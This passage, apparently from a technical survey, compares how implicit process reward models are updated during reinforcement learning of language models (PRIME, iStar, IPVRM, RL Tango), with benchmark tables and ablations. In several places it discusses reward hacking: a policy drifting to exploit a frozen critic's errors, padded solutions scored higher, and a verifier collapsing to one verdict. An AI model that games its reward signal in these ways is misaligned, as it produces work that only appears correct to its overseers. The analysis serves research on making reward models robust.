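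| Minerva Math | 32.7 | 36.4 | 39.3 | 38.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.8 | 35.4 | 40.3 | 42.1 |
| LeetCode | 21.7 | 28.3 | 31.1 | 33.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.8 | 26.7 | 27.5 | 28.6 |
| Reported average | 28.8 | 36.9 | 41.0 | 43.9 |

PRIME's reported lead over the outcome-only run at step 240 is 4.1 points. But that run's seven listed scores average 38.1, not the reported 36.9, which would reduce the lead to 2.9 points. PRIME still matched or beat the outcome-only run on every benchmark.

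PRIME averaged 43.9 at step 592, but these results include no outcome-only score at that step, so part of the gain may come from longer training. In a separate experiment that ran both methods for 800 steps, the team reports that PRIME still outperformed outcome-only training, by 3.7%. With 16 solutions per problem instead of four, the improvement was about 4.4%.

PRIME also needed only 40% as many steps as the outcome-only run to reach the same training reward, hence the paper's claim of 2.5-fold sample efficiency. Its final training reward was 6.9% higher. These rewards are the outcome check's scores on the training problems, so a critic that scored answers too highly could not have inflated them.

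However, each training step takes longer with PRIME. The paper's text gives the increase as 24%, but its timings of 680.3 seconds for PRIME and 530.7 for the outcome-only method work out to 28%. Updating the critic accounts for almost all of the extra time. Even with steps 28% longer, PRIME reached the same training reward as the outcome-only method in about half the time.

The token rewards also improved results with other training algorithms. At step 240, they raised the average from 36.0 to 37.8 with REINFORCE, from 36.1 to 37.8 with GRPO, and from 35.8 to 39.4 with PPO, which normally trains a separate network to predict rewards. The paper doesn't report the spread across repeated runs, so the size of each gain is uncertain, though all three are positive.

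VinePPO keeps step values current more directly, by sampling new continuations from the policy during training. Cui and colleagues ran both methods for 96 steps on a 1.1-billion-parameter model. VinePPO took 13.94 hours and reached 18.4% on MATH-500, while PRIME took 1.22 hours and reached 18.8%. The accuracies are close, so PRIME's main advantage here is that it ran about 11 times faster.

In one experiment, the team skipped the fine-tuning stage and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base directly. The policy overtook Qwen's own instruction-tuned version within 32 steps but levelled off at around step 50. The team suspects that the policy's solutions became less varied. This could also leave the critic with less training data, because the filter drops any problem on which all four attempts succeed or all four fail.

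### Frozen and updated critics

Cui and colleagues compared three critics to test whether updating the critic during reinforcement learning matters. Two started as EurusPRM, which the team had already trained from Eurus-2-7B-SFT on about 500,000 additional examples written by Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. One of these stayed frozen while the other kept training on the policy's solutions. The third was PRIME's default critic, which starts from the policy's initial weights.

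The team paired right solutions with wrong ones and measured how often the critic gave the right one the higher reward, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing.

| Critic | Prepared on extra data | Updated during training | Pair accuracy | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EurusPRM, frozen | Yes | No | Starts high, then falls | Weakest |
| EurusPRM, updated | Yes | Yes | Rises | Better than with the frozen copy |
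| Copy of the starting policy, updated | No | Yes | Rises | Best |

The plotted accuracies lie roughly between 50% and 75%, so even the updated critics misjudged many pairs. But as training went on, the frozen critic clearly got worse at judging the policy's solutions, while both updated critics got better.

The two EurusPRM runs differ only in whether the critic is updated, so they provide a matched comparison, which the studies of frozen critics lacked. The outcome-only run is also a frozen baseline for the default critic, though a trivial one, because without training that critic would give every token a reward of zero.

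More surprisingly, the default critic outperformed the updated EurusPRM, which started from the same weights and had been trained on far more data. Cui and colleagues suggest that the default critic is less affected by distribution shift because it learns only from the policy's own solutions. Timing may also matter, since EurusPRM influences the policy from the first update, along with any mistakes it learned from other models' text, whereas the default critic has no influence until it has learned something. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

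The accuracy curves also come from different policies, because each critic judged the solutions of the policy it was helping to train. A policy trained against a frozen critic tends to drift toward solutions that this critic overrates. The frozen critic's accuracy could therefore have fallen because the text was unfamiliar, because the policy had learned to exploit the critic's errors, or both. Scoring every policy's solutions with every critic would help separate these causes.

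The frozen EurusPRM's token rewards were also simply summed, so the comparison doesn't show whether PURE's or PAPO's rule would have helped as much as updating the PRM did.

### From whole solutions to steps

Pair accuracy measures how well the critic judges whole solutions, but the policy learns from the critic's token rewards. Suppose a correct solution has two steps and a total reward of 0.07. The critic could assign the two steps 0.035 each, 0.07 and 0, or 0.20 and −0.13. All three splits have the same loss and pair accuracy, but they would train the policy differently.

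Gao and colleagues call such token credits weakly identified, and report that a small implicit critic had an F1 score of only 25.4 on ProcessBench, the step-level test from Zheng and colleagues. Cui's team showed that its critic remained accurate at judging whole answers as the policy changed, but did not test its accuracy on individual steps in the policy's solutions.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) later examined the individual rewards that make up the total in conversations, in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*. They updated an implicit critic online while training a policy to tutor simulated students in math, and compared the ranking of rewards at each point in training with the critic's final ranking. Rankings of turns, or complete replies, stabilised quickly, but rankings of tokens took much longer. In one tutoring conversation, the rewards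 of identical tokens kept fluctuating between updates.

Their measure shows when the critic's scores stop changing, but those scores could still be wrong. Conversations with a simulated student also add randomness that a math solution doesn't have. Still, if PRIME's token rewards fluctuate in the same way, part of what they add to each update is noise.

Changing the size of PRIME's critic made little difference, which also fits the idea that the critic mainly judges whole solutions. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, critics of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters led to average scores of 32.0, 32.6 and 31.8 on math benchmarks. A larger critic might be expected to help if the gains came from judging individual steps in detail. This evidence is only indirect, since the labels may contain too little information for a larger critic to use.

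PRIME also tried using the critic's running total as a baseline, in place of PPO's network for predicting rewards. This raised the average from 35.8 to 36.6, while adding the token rewards to ordinary PPO raised it to 39.4. The running total should in principle estimate how promising a partial solution is, but its scale differs from the outcome check's 0 and 1, which may explain why it makes a poor baseline.

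All of PRIME's experiments keep the exact answer check in the reward, so they test an updated critic only as an addition to a reliable reward. Cui and colleagues present online updating as the main defence against reward hacking, but the experiments do not test whether it could prevent hacking without the check.

The answer check also supplies all the critic's labels, so retraining on a padded solution with the right answer would make the critic score that solution higher. *RL Tango* (2025) instead trains a verifier to write out its assessment of a solution.

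Cui and colleagues also argue that PRIME is safe because its token rewards are potential-based shaping, the family of methods that Forbes and colleagues adapted. But shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best policy only if the rewards it adds have the same total for every solution to a problem. PRIME's token rewards add up to r, which varies between solutions. The best policy would still stay the same if r differed from the outcome check only by a constant, but a critic that overrates a wrong solution by enough could make it more rewarding than a right one.

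### iStar: rewards for actions instead of tokens

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, extended the idea to agents, which are language models that act repeatedly in an environment. Their method is called iStar. A step in iStar is one action together with the reasoning the policy writes before it, and the whole step receives a single reward:

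step reward = β × log(critic's probability of the step / latest policy's probability of the step)

The reference model is the policy that has just produced the rollouts, whereas PRIME's default keeps the starting model. In the earlier example, where the token has a fixed reference probability of 0.3 and a critic probability of 0.6, its reward stays at 0.035 even after the policy's probability reaches 0.6. With the latest policy as the reference, the reward falls to zero because both probabilities are then 0.6.

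Updating the reference to the latest policy also makes the running total average over the ways the current model might continue. With a fixed reference, the total averages over the starting policy's possible continuations, which become less relevant as training proceeds.

iStar trains the critic with direct preference optimization, or DPO, which learns from pairs of rollouts for the same task:

loss = −log σ(r(better rollout) − r(worse rollout))

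This loss needs only a ranking, so it can handle tasks without a clear right or wrong outcome. To train the policy, iStar normalises the outcome rewards within each group of rollouts, separately normalises all the step rewards in the group, and adds the two. Each action gets credit only for its own step reward, whereas PRIME would also include the rewards of later actions. Adding empty steps therefore doesn't increase the credit for earlier ones.

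Liu and colleagues tested the method on WebShop, a simulated shop in which the agent must find and buy a product that matches an instruction. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy and reported the average and standard deviation of each result over three runs.

| Method | Tasks completed (%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 77.4 ± 1.1 | 87.6 ± 4.7 |
| PRIME | 81.5 ± 1.8 | 91.3 ± 0.6 |
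| GiGPO, which compares actions taken from identical states | 84.1 ± 3.9 | 91.2 ± 1.5 |
| iStar | 86.5 ± 2.8 | 93.6 ± 1.0 |

The lead over PRIME is 5.0 points in completed tasks. PRIME improved about as fast at the start, then stalled and fluctuated sharply. The lead over GiGPO is within the variation between runs. All of these numbers are based on each method's best validation score, so they don't show how well a policy performed at the end of training.

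An ablation suggests that iStar's advantage comes from computing rewards for whole steps instead of tokens. With token rewards, completion fell from 89.1% to 82.0% on WebShop, close to PRIME's result, and from 93.0% to 89.1% on VisualSokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Each figure comes from a single run, and iStar's 89.1% on WebShop is above its three-run average, so the true effect there may be smaller.

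The other two changes matter less, judging by PRIME's own experiments. Training rewards were similar whether the reference was the current policy or the starting model. The average score after 96 steps was 32.4 with DPO and 32.3 with cross-entropy. Both comparisons used single solutions to math and programming problems, and the choice of reference might matter more in long tasks where the policy's behaviour changes substantially.

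iStar also outperformed the puzzle's built-in step rewards. VisualSokoban gives points for pushing a box onto a target and takes them away for pushing it off. A policy trained with these rewards solved 87.5% of puzzles in one run, against 85.9% with the outcome reward alone and 93.0% with iStar. Hand-written step rewards can penalise necessary moves, such as temporarily pushing a box off its target, while a critic trained on outcomes can learn that such moves lead to success.

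SOTOPIA, a set of simulated social situations, has no exact outcome to check, so GPT-4o grades the agent on a ten-point scale for how well it achieves its goal. On the hard scenarios, the average score rose from 7.92 to 8.06 when the policy talked to a copy of itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. The paper reports these gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points as 14% and 48%, but they are increases of about 2% and 7%.

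Liu and colleagues did not test iStar with a frozen critic or report the critic's accuracy during training. Their results support rewarding whole actions, but the evidence that updating an implicit critic keeps it accurate still comes from PRIME's comparison of solution pairs.

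## IPVRM: an online update that drives the critic to chance, and its repair

PRIME's critic became better at judging whole solutions as it trained on the policy's rollouts. IPVRM (Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model), which Gao and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, also trains a log-ratio critic on the outcome check, but in one of its experiments plain online updating reduced the critic to chance. The method grew out of an objection to how critics like PRIME's learn.

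### What a solution's total leaves open

Because PRIME's loss depends only on a solution's total, a critic can fit the label while blaming the wrong step. Two critics could spread the same total over the steps of solution C to the 16/64 problem in opposite ways:

| | Step 1: divide by 8, giving 2/8 (valid) | Step 2: answer 1/6 (wrong) | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 | +0.01 | −0.08 | −0.07 | 0.659 |
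| Critic 2 | −0.08 | +0.01 | −0.07 | 0.659 |

Critic 1 penalises the wrong answer, while Critic 2 penalises the valid division. Since σ(−0.07) is about 0.483, both have a loss of −log(1 − 0.483), or 0.659. Training on this solution therefore doesn't favour Critic 1, even though Critic 2's rewards would teach the policy to avoid a valid step.

Other solutions can settle the question. If another rollout starts with the same division and reaches 1/4, its label pushes the division's score up. If the critic's totals for every possible solution were known, only one split would remain, because the identity behind PRIME's running totals computes each running total from the totals of its continuations. *From r to Q* (2024) proves the related result that when a model writes text token by token, each reward function corresponds to exactly one set of optimal values. The ambiguity therefore comes from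 limited data, since PRIME samples four solutions per problem and long solutions rarely share more than their opening words.

The critic has to fill the gaps by generalising from similar wording elsewhere. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares log-ratio critics with critics that compute a reward through a separate output layer. When both used the same language model, data and loss, the log-ratio critics relied more on superficial features of individual tokens and often generalised worse.

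### Training the score of every prefix

IPVRM keeps the log-ratio but trains it on every prefix. After each token, it takes the running total and divides by the number of tokens so far:

prefix score = (β / tokens so far) × sum of log(critic's probability / reference model's probability)

Without the division, longer prefixes would tend to have larger scores simply because they add up more terms. The loss compares each prefix's score with the outcome of the whole solution:

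loss for a prefix of a right solution = −log σ(score − m)

loss for a prefix of a wrong solution = −log[1 − σ(score + m)]

The solution's loss is the average loss over its prefixes. The margin m pushes the scores of correct solutions above m and those of wrong solutions below −m. Gao and colleagues set m to 5 and β to 10.

These labels look crude because every prefix of C counts as a failure, including the one that ends after the valid division. On C alone, the new loss would even favour Critic 2, which gives that prefix a negative score. Other rollouts have to correct this. If the policy reaches 1/4 in three out of four solutions that begin by dividing by 8, three of the four labels push the prefix's score up, and without a margin the loss is lowest when σ(score) is 0.75. Once the policy has answered 1/6, every label is a failure, so the best prediction now drops to zero at the step that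 contains the error.

The target is the policy's chance of finishing correctly from a given prefix, as with *Math-Shepherd*'s soft labels. IPVRM uses the rest of the existing rollout instead of sampling new continuations from the prefix. This requires no extra sampling but gives a much noisier estimate for any single prefix.

Whether a solution succeeds or fails doesn't show whether a given prefix contains errors, so a well-trained IPVRM critic would score solution B's lucky cancellation highly. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and accept it to get a label at every token. *FreePRM* (2025) also gives every step the label of the final answer, but treats it as a noisy judgment of the step's correctness and adds a "buffer" probability to absorb label errors.

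The scores also aren't calibrated probabilities, because the margin distorts them. Right solutions usually can't reach a margin of 5, because of the same limit that keeps PRIME's scores for them low. If the reference model solves a problem half the time and its solutions are 200 tokens long, the average final score of the right ones can't exceed 10 × 0.69 / 200, or about 0.035. Most of the separation therefore has to come from lowering the scores of wrong solutions.

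To train the policy, IPVRM uses the difference between neighbouring prefixes:

signal for a token = running total after the token − running total before it

This difference equals β times the token's log-ratio, so the token reward has the same formula as in PRIME, and only the critic's training differs.

The loss and the signal are still mismatched, because the loss trains the length-normalised score while the signal uses the running total. If the score stays at −0.1 over a stretch of tokens, the predicted chance of success hasn't changed, but the running total still falls by 0.1 per token. IPVRM then normalises the signals across all rollouts for a problem, which removes any part they share, but a solution with a lower score than the others would still lose credit at every token, including the harmless ones.

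### Accuracy on individual steps

Before any reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues trained each critic on pairs of solutions from the starting policy, one right and one wrong per problem, and then measured its F1 on ProcessBench. The implicit PRM in the table is the kind of critic PRIME uses, DPO-RM learns from ranked pairs, and Q-RM is an explicit reward model.

| Starting model | Implicit PRM | DPO-RM | Q-RM | IPVRM |
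|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 38.2 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 42.4 | 45.3 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 27.5 | 27.3 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 31.9 | 37.7 | 38.3 |

IPVRM leads the implicit PRM by 13.7 points on the smallest model but by only 3.4 on the largest. The lead also depends on the scoring procedure. These results come from scoring each step by its own tokens, whereas the older procedure uses the running total up to the end of the step. Under the older procedure, IPVRM scores 32.1 on Qwen3-0.6B and the implicit PRM scores 23.8, a lead of 8.3 points.

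Most of the gain comes from training on prefixes. Without the margin, IPVRM still scored 37.0 on Qwen3-0.6B.

The critics differed less when choosing among whole solutions from the starting policy. On Qwen3-0.6B, IPVRM chose correctly 28.1% of the time and the implicit PRM 25.1%, and on Qwen3-8B the two were almost level at 46.8% and 46.7%. Gao and colleagues conclude that training on totals can overfit to the format of the policy's solutions, which label each step with a tag such as ASSESS or VERIFY. ProcessBench solutions lack these tags, but the task differs too, so the gap could also reflect the difficulty of judging steps.

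Changing the prefix weights shows a trade-off between the two tasks. Giving early prefixes more weight raised the F1 score on Qwen3-0.6B to 40.1 but lowered accuracy at choosing MATH-500 solutions from 45.2% to 43.1%. Giving late prefixes more weight lowered the F1 score to 37.2 and raised accuracy to 46.5%.

All of these step-level tests came before the policy started to change, so they show that IPVRM starts with a better critic, but not whether online updates keep its step judgments accurate.

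### Updating tokens the policy didn't choose

Ordinary reinforcement learning updates the policy only on the tokens it sampled. Gao and colleagues add distribution-level RL (DistRL), which also updates likely alternatives. At each position, DistRL uses the critic to score every token to which the policy gave a probability of at least 0.1. If the policy gives "4" a probability of 0.6 and "6" a probability of 0.3 as the denominator of its answer, the critic scores both, even though the rollout contains only one of them.

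A language model computes probabilities for its whole vocabulary at once, so DistRL needs no extra rollouts. DistRL gives these updates a weight of 0.1 and keeps the usual update on the sampled tokens, including the outcome reward. On average, only 1.33 tokens per position pass the threshold, so most positions have no alternative token to update.

These updates use the latest policy as the reference in the critic's log-ratio. Replacing it with the fixed starting model lowered the average score on Qwen3-0.6B from 16.7 to 15.2. PRIME found little difference between the two references, but it doesn't update unsampled tokens.

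The critic's signal for a single token is very weak. Gao and colleagues tested it on 2,500 possible next tokens in MATH-500 solutions, completing the solution once after each. The size of the running total predicted success with an AUC of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance, but the one-token difference had a correlation of only 0.02 with the outcome. They therefore describe the difference as a local training signal, not an estimate of eventual success.

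With the same critic, DistRL raised the average policy score by 0.1 to 1.4 points. According to the paper's abstract, DistRL gives only limited gains with unreliable critics, but on Qwen3-0.6B it added 1.4 points with the implicit PRM and only 0.4 with IPVRM.

### Five ways to handle the critic during training

Gao and colleagues then tested online updating by training Llama-3.2-1B with a frozen IPVRM critic and with each of four versions of the update. ADB (Adaptive Difficulty Boundary) and DLW (Dynamic Loss Weighting) both correct for unequal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

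| Configuration | ADB | DLW | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen critic | – | – | Baseline |
| Naive update | No | No | Critic's accuracy quickly falls toward chance, and the policy does worse than with the frozen critic |
| DLW only | No | Yes | Training is stable and the policy improves |
| ADB only | Yes | No | Training is stable and the policy improves |
| ADB and DLW | Yes | Yes | Best overall |

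The naive update used fresh rollouts and correct outcome labels, yet it performed worse than not updating the critic at all. But the ablation covers only one weak model, Llama-3.2-1B, whose average over five math benchmarks rose only from 3.6 to 4.8 even with the full method. The paper plots the five results as curves and doesn't report the spread across repeated runs.

Both corrections use the share of a problem's rollouts that are correct. DLW multiplies the loss for each correct solution by the share of rollouts that are incorrect, and the loss for each incorrect solution by the share that are correct. If three of four rollouts are correct, each correct one gets a weight of 0.25 and the incorrect one gets 0.75, so the correct and incorrect groups have equal total weight.

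ADB adds the log-odds of success to the score inside the sigmoid:

shift = log(share right / share wrong)

If three of four solutions are right, the shift is log 3, or about 1.10. Without a margin, a critic that scores every solution zero would then predict 0.75, already the correct average for the problem. It would only need to learn what separates the right solutions from the wrong one.

The margin changes this. The table below shows how strongly each version of the loss would initially push scores up or down for that problem if all scores were zero and m were 5.

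| Update | Upward push from three right solutions | Downward push from one wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 2.98 | 0.99 |
| ADB only | 2.94 | 1.00 |
| DLW only | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| ADB and DLW | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The naive update pushes scores up three times as hard as it pushes them down, so text common to all four solutions scores higher whether or not it helps. DLW removes this imbalance. ADB alone barely changes it, because a shift of 1.10 is small next to a margin of 5. However, ADB alone also prevented the collapse.

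The makeup of the training batches may be one reason. Gao and colleagues sampled four rollouts for each of 512 problems, then selected 256 problems with both right and wrong answers. But even with DistRL, only about 7.7% of Llama-3.2-1B's training rollouts were right, or about 158 of 2,048. At most about 158 problems could therefore have had a right answer, too few to fill the 256 places. The paper doesn't explain what filled the rest.

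The naive update may have trained the critic on many groups of four wrong answers. Either correction would have effectively removed those groups, because DLW gives a wrong solution zero weight when none of the rollouts are right, and ADB's shift becomes so negative that the loss vanishes. This would explain why each correction works alone, but it is an inference from the reported numbers.

The paper also compares three Qwen3-0.6B policies trained with DistRL. The average score was 14.7 with a naively updated implicit PRM, 15.4 with a naively updated IPVRM and 16.7 with a balanced IPVRM. Balancing added 1.3 points, more than the 0.7 gained by switching from the implicit PRM to IPVRM. Even with naive updates, the IPVRM policy scored above the 14.5 from training on the outcome check alone. The comparison includes no frozen critic, so it doesn't show whether the naive update helped or hurt.

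### Why PRIME's critic improved

PRIME also updates its critic on fresh rollouts, without ADB or DLW, and its accuracy rose. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | PRIME | IPVRM with naive updates |
|---|---|---|
| Size of policy and critic | 7 billion parameters | 1 billion parameters |
| Rollouts per problem | 4 | 4 |
| Problems kept | 20–80% of answers right | Both right and wrong answers |
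| Critic's loss | On the solution's total | On every prefix, with a margin |
| β | 0.05 | 10 |
| Critic's learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| Critic's accuracy | Rises | Falls toward chance |

With four rollouts per problem, both prompt filters keep the same kinds of math problems, so the filtering rule can't explain the difference. The supply of suitable problems might explain it. PRIME's training reward rose from about 0.36 to nearly 0.50, so its policy produced many more right answers than Llama-3.2-1B did. Cui and colleagues write that filtering balances the critic's data, but they tested the filter only in training without a critic, where it made the rewards less variable.

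The IPVRM ablation directly supports class imbalance as the explanation for IPVRM's collapse, because adding either correction prevented it. Imbalance also affects critics that learn from human labels. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct and argues that this biases critics toward approving flawed reasoning. *RL Tango*, which trains a verifier that gives written verdicts, also has to handle one-sided verdicts.

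But imbalance doesn't always do much damage. In the solution-choosing test from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, balancing right and wrong solutions within each problem raised the cross-entropy critic's accuracy only from 48.4% to 49.0%. Balancing only the dataset as a whole lowered it to 47.8%. These critics were trained offline, so the results don't rule out a larger effect when the critic and policy change together.

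IPVRM's loss may be more sensitive to imbalance than PRIME's because early tokens belong to more prefixes and so get more weight. If every prefix has the same error, the first token in a 200-token solution gets almost six times the average token's weight in the update, whereas PRIME weights all tokens equally. Solutions to the same problem are most alike at the start, so IPVRM concentrates its updates on tokens that provide little evidence about which solution is right. No experiment has tested whether this contributes to the collapse. The same loss worked on the balanced pairs used before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't cause a collapse by itself.

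PRIME can work with a small model. Cui and colleagues used it to raise a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's average score on five benchmarks from 48.9 to 52.0, though they didn't report the critic's accuracy. In Gao and colleagues' runs, PRIME beat outcome-only training on both Qwen models but trailed it on both Llama models, by 0.3 points on the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.6 on the 3-billion-parameter one. The policy's initial skill may matter more than its size, since a weak policy produces few correct answers for the critic to learn from.

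IPVRM's critic trained online at 100 times the learning rate of PRIME's critic and 200 times the rate of its own earlier training. A critic that changes this fast could overfit to each batch, which might explain why its accuracy fell to chance. However, Gao and colleagues used LoRA for reinforcement learning, which trains small added matrices in place of the full weights and usually needs higher rates. The two methods differ much less in the ratio of the critic's learning rate to the policy's, which was 3.3 in IPVRM and 2 in PRIME. Repeating the naive online update at a lower rate would test whether the learning rate was responsible. Running PRIME's loss on Llama-3.2-1B and recording the critic's accuracy would help separate the effect of the loss from that of the model.

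## RL Tango: a verifier that writes out its judgments, trained in turns with the policy

*RL Tango* (Kaiwen Zha and colleagues, May 2025; presented at NeurIPS 2025) uses a language model, called the verifier, as its critic. The verifier discusses each step in words before judging it, whereas the critics in PRIME and IPVRM give each token a number without an explanation. Reinforcement learning trains both the verifier and the policy, and the outcome check is the only source of labels.

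### Rewards for the policy and the verifier

The policy writes its solution with a tag around each step. The verifier reads the problem and the solution, but not the correct answer. For each step, it writes a short analysis ending in "correct" or "incorrect", and then it gives a verdict on the whole solution.

In a solution with K steps, each step earns the policy +1/K if the verifier accepts it and −1/K if the verifier rejects it. The step advantages follow *DeepSeekMath*'s rule, which normalises all the step rewards in a group together. The total advantage is a blend:

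advantage = (1 − α) × outcome advantage + α × step advantage

With GRPO, α starts at 0.1 and decays towards 0.001. If the verifier judges every step of the four 16/64 solutions correctly, the step advantages are the same as in the first section's table, with +2 for A's valid division and 0 for B's lucky cancellation. The blended advantages are then 1.1 and 0.9 at α = 0.1. At α = 0.001, they are 1.001 and 0.999, so the verifier has almost no influence. Its influence is larger in longer solutions, where the sum covers more steps.

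Zha and colleagues divide each step's reward by K, the number of steps in the solution, so that the policy gains nothing by adding steps, but the normalisation partly undoes this. If a group has one two-step solution and one four-step solution, and the verifier accepts every step, each step earns 0.5 in the short solution and 0.25 in the long one. The average over all six steps is 0.33. Subtracting it makes every step of the short solution positive and every step of the long one negative, although both solutions are flawless. If the verifier rejects every step, the signs flip and the longer solution is favoured.

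The verifier's own reward is simpler:

reward = verdict score + 0.8 × format score

The verdict score is 1 if the final verdict agrees with the outcome check and 0 otherwise. The format score starts at 1 and drops for faults such as a missing step analysis. Neither score depends on whether the step verdicts are right.

This is a problem for Solution B, whose answer is correct despite an invalid cancellation. A verifier that detects the cancellation and rejects the solution scores 0. A verifier scores 1 if it misses the cancellation, or if it rejects that step but approves the solution anyway.

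RL Tango alternates between three policy updates and one verifier update. It trains the verifier alone for 40 steps before the policy uses its judgments, because the verifier's rewards are full-sized from the start. In PRIME, the critic's rewards start at zero and its influence grows gradually.

### Collapse to a single verdict

Early in training, most of the policy's solutions are wrong, so a verifier that always answers "incorrect" is usually right. The team found that its verifier quickly learned to do this.

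GRPO makes the collapse hard to escape. The verifier writes several assessments of each solution, and GRPO computes their advantages by comparing their scores. If every assessment ends in "incorrect", they all get the same verdict score, even when the solution is right. The verdict then contributes nothing to the advantages, so it doesn't push the verifier toward the correct answer.

The repair multiplies the advantages by a weight that depends on whether the solution is right or wrong. The weight is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of solutions in that class. Suppose a batch contains 10 right solutions and 90 wrong ones:

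| | Right solutions | Wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the batch | 10 | 90 |
| Weight of each | 1/√10 = 0.316 | 1/√90 = 0.105 |
| Share of total weight without the repair | 10% | 90% |
| Share of total weight with the repair | 25% | 75% |

Each right solution now counts three times as much as a wrong one, so the wrong solutions outweigh the right ones by three to one, down from nine to one. Full balance would require a ninefold weight. IPVRM's loss weights do achieve full balance within each problem. The team also averages the weights over recent batches so that they change smoothly.

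The reweighting has to take effect before the collapse is complete, because multiplying an advantage of zero by any weight still gives zero. *RL Tango* gives no figures for the collapse and doesn't compare the square root with other weightings, so it is unclear how much imbalance a verifier that writes out its judgments can tolerate.

Verdicts can also become one-sided for other reasons. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a critic to compare the policy's answer with an expert's and allows it to call a tie. When the critic did not write out its reasoning first, it always called a tie, so the policy had nothing to learn from.

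### Results on mathematics and other tasks

The policy was a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The verifier started from Qwen2.5-7B, a general model that is weaker at mathematics but accepts longer inputs. The team ran three reinforcement learning algorithms for 200 policy steps each, once with only the outcome reward and once with Tango.

| Algorithm | Math, outcome only | Math, Tango | Other tasks, outcome only | Other tasks, Tango |
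|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.0 | 46.1 | 57.6 | 61.1 |
| RLOO (leave-one-out baseline) | 37.2 | 46.7 | 57.4 | 61.8 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.1 | 46.9 | 57.0 | 61.6 |

Before reinforcement learning, the policy averaged 25.8 across five math benchmarks (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench) and 52.8 across tasks in logic, code, common sense and reading tables. None of these non-math tasks were part of the reinforcement learning.

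Tango raised math accuracy by more than nine points with every algorithm, but much of the gain comes from small tests. With GRPO, three more correct answers raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 10% to 20%, and six more raised it on AMC 2023 from 50% to 65%. The gains of 6.8 and 7.0 points on the much larger MATH-500 and OlympiadBench are probably better estimates of the effect. Each policy gave one answer per problem, and the paper reports no repeated training runs.

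With Tango, the policy needed 60 steps to match the MATH-500 accuracy that GRPO reached after 200. Those 60 steps don't include the verifier's 40 warm-up steps or its roughly 20 updates during the policy's training. The verifier also writes an analysis of every solution the policy produces. *RL Tango* doesn't report running times, so the saving in compute could be much smaller than the saving in steps.

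The team also retrained PRIME on the same data and from the same base model. Tango averaged 49.5 on the five math tests after 300 training steps, and PRIME averaged 44.8. Most of this lead comes from three more problems solved on AIME 2025 and four more on AMC 2023. On MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, Tango led by 2.0 and 1.6 points. The two methods also differ in the critic's starting model, its loss and the weight of the step rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of written verdicts.

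The math experiments show that a policy learns more with this verifier than without one, but none of them includes a frozen verifier, so they don't show how much of the gain depends on continuing to train the verifier.

### Testing the step verdicts

The math training data have no step labels, so the team could track only the verifier's final verdicts during training. The F1 score of these verdicts on the training solutions rose steadily, but the paper doesn't define the score. One common version, which treats correct solutions as the positive class, rises as the policy improves even if the verifier doesn't. For example, a verifier that approves every solution scores 0.46 when 30% of solutions are correct and 0.75 when 60% are.

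After training, the verifier's average F1 score on ProcessBench was 43.9.

| Part of ProcessBench | Tango's verifier | Skywork-PRM-7B | EurusPRM-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted as a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.1 | 70.8 | 56.6 | 36.5 |
| MATH | 48.2 | 53.6 | 43.0 | 36.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 37.8 | 22.9 | 27.3 | 29.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 36.3 | 21.0 | 26.8 | 27.4 |
| Average | 43.9 | 42.1 | 35.1 | 32.6 |

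Tango's verifier did best on the two Olympiad-level sets and trailed Skywork's PRM by almost 18 points on grade-school problems. The paper calls its average the state of the art for models of this size, but that holds only among the critics the paper lists. PURE's PRM, which learned from human step labels, scored 57.5. The paper gives no ProcessBench score for the verifier before training, so the gain of about 11 points is measured against a related model, the instruction-tuned Qwen in the table, and is only a rough guide to how much training helped.

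One of the paper's examples shows how a verifier can reach the right final verdict through poor step judgments. The problem asks for which integers n a square root is real, and the policy divides the values of log n into intervals. The verifier confuses log n with n and rejects step 11, which lists the intervals, because n must be an integer. Step 12 does contain a mistake, since it treats a positive number divided by a negative one as positive, but the verifier rejects it for the same wrong reason as step 11. The policy's answer is wrong, so the final verdict of "incorrect" would get the full verdict score.

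To measure step accuracy during training, Zha and colleagues turned to a simpler task in which a program can label every step. The policy receives a list of words and has to join their last letters. Step n must give the last letters of the first n words. Both models started from Qwen2.5-1.5B and trained on lists of 2 to 10 words, and the test lists had up to 12. The team compared four configurations:

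| Configuration | Policy's accuracy | Verifier's step F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models train | Highest | Rises steadily |
| Only the verifier trains | – | Rises, then soon levels off |
| Only the policy trains, with a frozen verifier | Flat for 20 steps, ends below outcome-only training | Changes slightly |
| Policy trains on the outcome check alone | Between the two above | – |

The verifier's step judgments improved even though its reward depended only on the final verdict and format, which is the most direct evidence for Tango's central claim. The second row also suggests that a changing policy helps the verifier, because a fixed policy soon stopped producing useful examples.

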